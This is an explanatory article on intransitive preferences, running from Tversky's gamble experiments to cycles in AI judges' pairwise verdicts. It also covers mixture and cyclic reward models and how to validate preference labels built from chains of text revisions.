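Tversky tested the rule with five gambles, which ranged in equal steps from a 7-in-24 chance of winning \$5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning \$4.00. Each probability was shown as a black sector on a disc, without numbers, so the odds of neighbouring gambles looked much alike. In a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, eight mostly chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better odds when comparing the two extremes. Over the next five weeks, those eight chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times.

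One of the eight students took the bigger prize in 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those four figures multiplies the odds and predicts that this student would choose the \$5.00 gamble over the \$4.00 one 99.7% of the time, but the student did so only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had a cycle in their choices. When Tversky asked one participant whether his way of choosing might lead to intransitive preferences, he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

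The pattern from the preliminary session was less common when the steps between gambles were larger. Among 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences in probability. If readers judge texts in the same way, a chain of light edits is more likely to produce circular preferences than a chain of heavy ones.

Psychologists still disagree about how strong this evidence is. Tversky found statistically significant intransitivity in five of the eight students. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) report that a 1985 reanalysis corrected an error in the test and left only one, while newer methods give three. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence, partly because a person might rank options consistently at any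 given moment but differently on another day. Across four replications, Ranyard and colleagues find strong evidence against transitivity for between a fifth and a quarter of participants, depending on the definition. Some people probably have intransitive preferences, but the gambles were designed to produce them, and nobody has run this experiment on successive drafts of a text.

### Cycles in AI judges

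AI judges label much of today's preference data, and cycles in their preferences are easier to count. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare every pair of answers from three models to each AlpacaEval instruction. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% in every case.

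A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but it still produced some cycles on instructions where the order didn't change its choices. Letting the judge declare ties made cycles more common, which is a drawback of the tie labels recommended earlier.

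The rate for models of similar quality is probably more relevant to chains of revisions, since successive versions tend to be close in quality. But the versions also share much of their text, which by Thurstone's argument should make them easier to compare. None of the answers in the study were revisions of one another, and both judges are now old.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but it uses a different measure. It draws an arrow between every two answers to a question and counts the answers that lie on a cycle, meaning that one can follow arrows from the answer and get back to it. Suppose seven answers are perfectly ranked, except that the last beats the first. All seven are on a cycle, so the rate is 100%, but only 5 of the 35 possible groups of three are cyclic. *ELSPR* also draws arrows both ways when the judge's verdict depends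 on the order in which the answers are shown. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three count as intransitive, though a judge who can't see small differences would give the same verdicts.

They then removed the verdicts that caused cycles, about a fifth of the data, and trained a smaller judge on the rest. 50.5% of its answers were part of cycles, compared with 64.3% when trained on all the data. Its agreement with human annotators was only slightly higher, at 67.1% compared with 66.5%.

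### Several consistent orderings

A group can have cyclic preferences when none of its members do. Suppose that three people read the three drafts above, and each cares about only one quality:

| Reader cares about | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Correctness | First, third, second |
| Clarity | Second, first, third |
| Brevity | Third, second, first |

Two of the three prefer the second draft to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Condorcet described this paradox in elections.

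Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that something similar happens inside a single language model. They had seven open models choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. If each item had one score and choices varied only through random noise, then whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A would beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed fixed.

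Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_k w_k\Big[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\Big].$$

For each answer, the model uses ordering $k$ with probability $w_k$. It then picks at random with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise follows the scores $\theta$ within that ordering. This mixture of orderings often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B needed the equivalent of about four equally common orderings for the accident dilemmas and two for the jokes.

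The explanation doesn't cover every case. Gemma 3 12B broke the transitivity rule on jokes, cities and isotopes, but the fit found just one ordering for each. For OLMo 3 7B, the fit needed almost five orderings for city populations, a question with one right answer. Those can hardly be five points of view, so some may be different ways of guessing.

The idea fits a team of human revisers quite well, though. One editor makes a draft clearer, another shortens it, and a fact-checker puts back what the others cut. Each has a consistent aim and improves the text by that standard. Pooling their edits under the single label "the revision is better" combines three different standards into one score. The label doesn't show who made each edit or why, but if the dataset records either, a developer can train a separate score for each aim and decide openly how to weigh them.

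### What repeated revision achieves

Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, trained one model both to write summaries and to revise them. Their ideal reviser changes a text $y$ into $y'$ with probability

$$\pi_\dagger(y' \mid x, y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x, y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y' \text{ beats } y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The formula directly uses the probability that a revision beats the current text and doesn't assume that texts have scores, so it also applies to intransitive preferences. The ideal reviser can then go in circles, even though each revision beats the text before it. For the three drafts above, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that treats all three alike, the reviser turns the first draft into the second, the second into the third and the third back into the first, each with a probability of 99.3%.

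Repeated revision helped in the experiments. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles, with GPT-4 comparing each version to a human-written summary. The model's win rate reached about 90% after five revisions. Its lead over a DPO model was 10.5 points with no revision, 15.2 after five and 14.9 after six, though the drop between five and six revisions is too small to mean anything. On Reddit posts, the fourth revision was best. Models trained with plain DPO or IPO gained nothing from revising their own summaries.

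These win rates compare each version with the same human summary, not with the other versions, so they are weaker evidence than they seem if the judge's preferences are intransitive. When Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a fixed opponent, using each model as the opponent in turn, only a fifth kept the same place in every ranking.

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared the versions directly. A Llama model criticizes an answer, rewrites it, and judges whether the new version is better. If it is, the model repeats the process from the new version, up to ten times. Otherwise, it stops. In these chains, the fifth revision beat the original answer 100% of the time and beat the second revision 81% of the time. When the model kept revising without a judge, the fifth revision beat the second only 33% of the time. Labeling the later revision as better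 in such unjudged chains would therefore be wrong for about two-thirds of the pairs made from the second and fifth revisions.

The comparison makes the judge look somewhat better than it is, because a chain reaches a fifth revision only if the judge has approved all five. The method also can't produce data containing a cycle, because it compares each new version only with the one just before it and stops as soon as the judge prefers the older text.

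The judge became less reliable as the versions improved. Cayir and colleagues repeated each comparison ten times in random order. The judge always confirmed its preference for the first revision over the original, but the confirmation rate fell to 80% within four revisions. It was close to 50% when the judge compared the last version it had accepted with the one it had rejected. If a judge is guessing once the text has stopped improving, it accepts an average of one pointless revision per chain. The average chain took 3.4 rounds, so such revisions could make up a sizeable share of the labels.

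Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.8% on AlpacaEval after fine-tuning on the final versions alone, compared with 79.3% after fine-tuning on the original answers. This comparison doesn't test the labels, because nobody trained a model on the pairs within the chains.

### Models that allow cycles

A single score can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) replaces the score with a list of numbers, $v(y)$, and compares two texts with

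$$s(y_1, y_2) = v(y_1)^{\top} W\, v(y_2), \qquad P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(s),$$

where the matrix $W$ satisfies $W^\top = -W$, so that swapping the texts reverses the sign. With two numbers per text, $v(y)$ can be a point on a circle and $s$ the sine of the angle from one text to the other. Put the first draft at 0°, the second at 120° and the third at 240°. Each step forward is then a third of a turn, with $s = 0.87$, so the second draft beats the first, the third beats the second and the first beats the third, each 70% of the time.

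The circle has no room for a clear winner. A fourth answer that beats all three drafts would have to be less than half a turn ahead of every one of them, and no such point exists. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, solve this by adding the ordinary score back in:

$$s(y_1, y_2) = r(y_1) - r(y_2) + v(y_1)^{\top} W\, v(y_2).$$

In the example, the circular part never exceeds 1, so if an answer's ordinary score is 3 higher than the drafts', it beats each draft at least 88% of the time.

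On artificial data containing both a cycle and a clear winner, this combined model learned faster than the purely circular one and ended up more accurate. The gains were small on RewardBench 2, a newer edition of the test for judges. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base, the best combined model scored 70.95%, a Bradley–Terry model 70.10% and the best circular model 70.08%. Huang and colleagues emphasize the test's section on equally good answers, where the combined model scored 74.51% and Bradley–Terry 73.53%. Those scores would match 76 and 75 right answers out of 102, so the difference may be a single answer. RewardBench 2 is also poorly suited to finding cycles because its questions have right answers.

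Allowing cycles also changes the goal of training, because there may be no best response. Huang and colleagues aim for a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of responses that wins at least half the time against any alternative. With the three drafts, the model would write each one a third of the time.

Models that can represent intransitive preferences don't help when revisions are the only source of labels. An ordinary score already fits those labels perfectly, so the part of the model that represents cycles can't improve the fit. A developer first has to collect comparisons in which an earlier draft could be preferred to a later one.

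### Comparing the last version with the first

The easiest such comparison to run is a blind re-comparison of the first and last versions in a sample of chains. The result is easier to interpret alongside the win rate for single steps. Suppose a chain has four revisions, and judges prefer each version to the one before it 70% of the time. If every revision is a real improvement and the other 30% of verdicts are random disagreement, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the last version beats the first 97% of the time. If instead 30% of revisions do as much harm as the others do good, the last version wins about 78% of the time.

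A much lower figure doesn't prove that preferences are cyclic, since one very bad revision can outweigh several small improvements. To distinguish between these explanations, the same judges have to compare three versions from one chain in all three pairings, and the rate of cycles has to be compared with the 25% that guessing would produce. But a developer who only wants to know whether the last version should be labeled as preferred doesn't need to find the cause. If judges prefer the last version to the first, the two can be used as a preference pair whose label has been tested. If they prefer the first, the labels on the individual steps are suspect as well, because a model that learns from all of them will still rank the last version highest.
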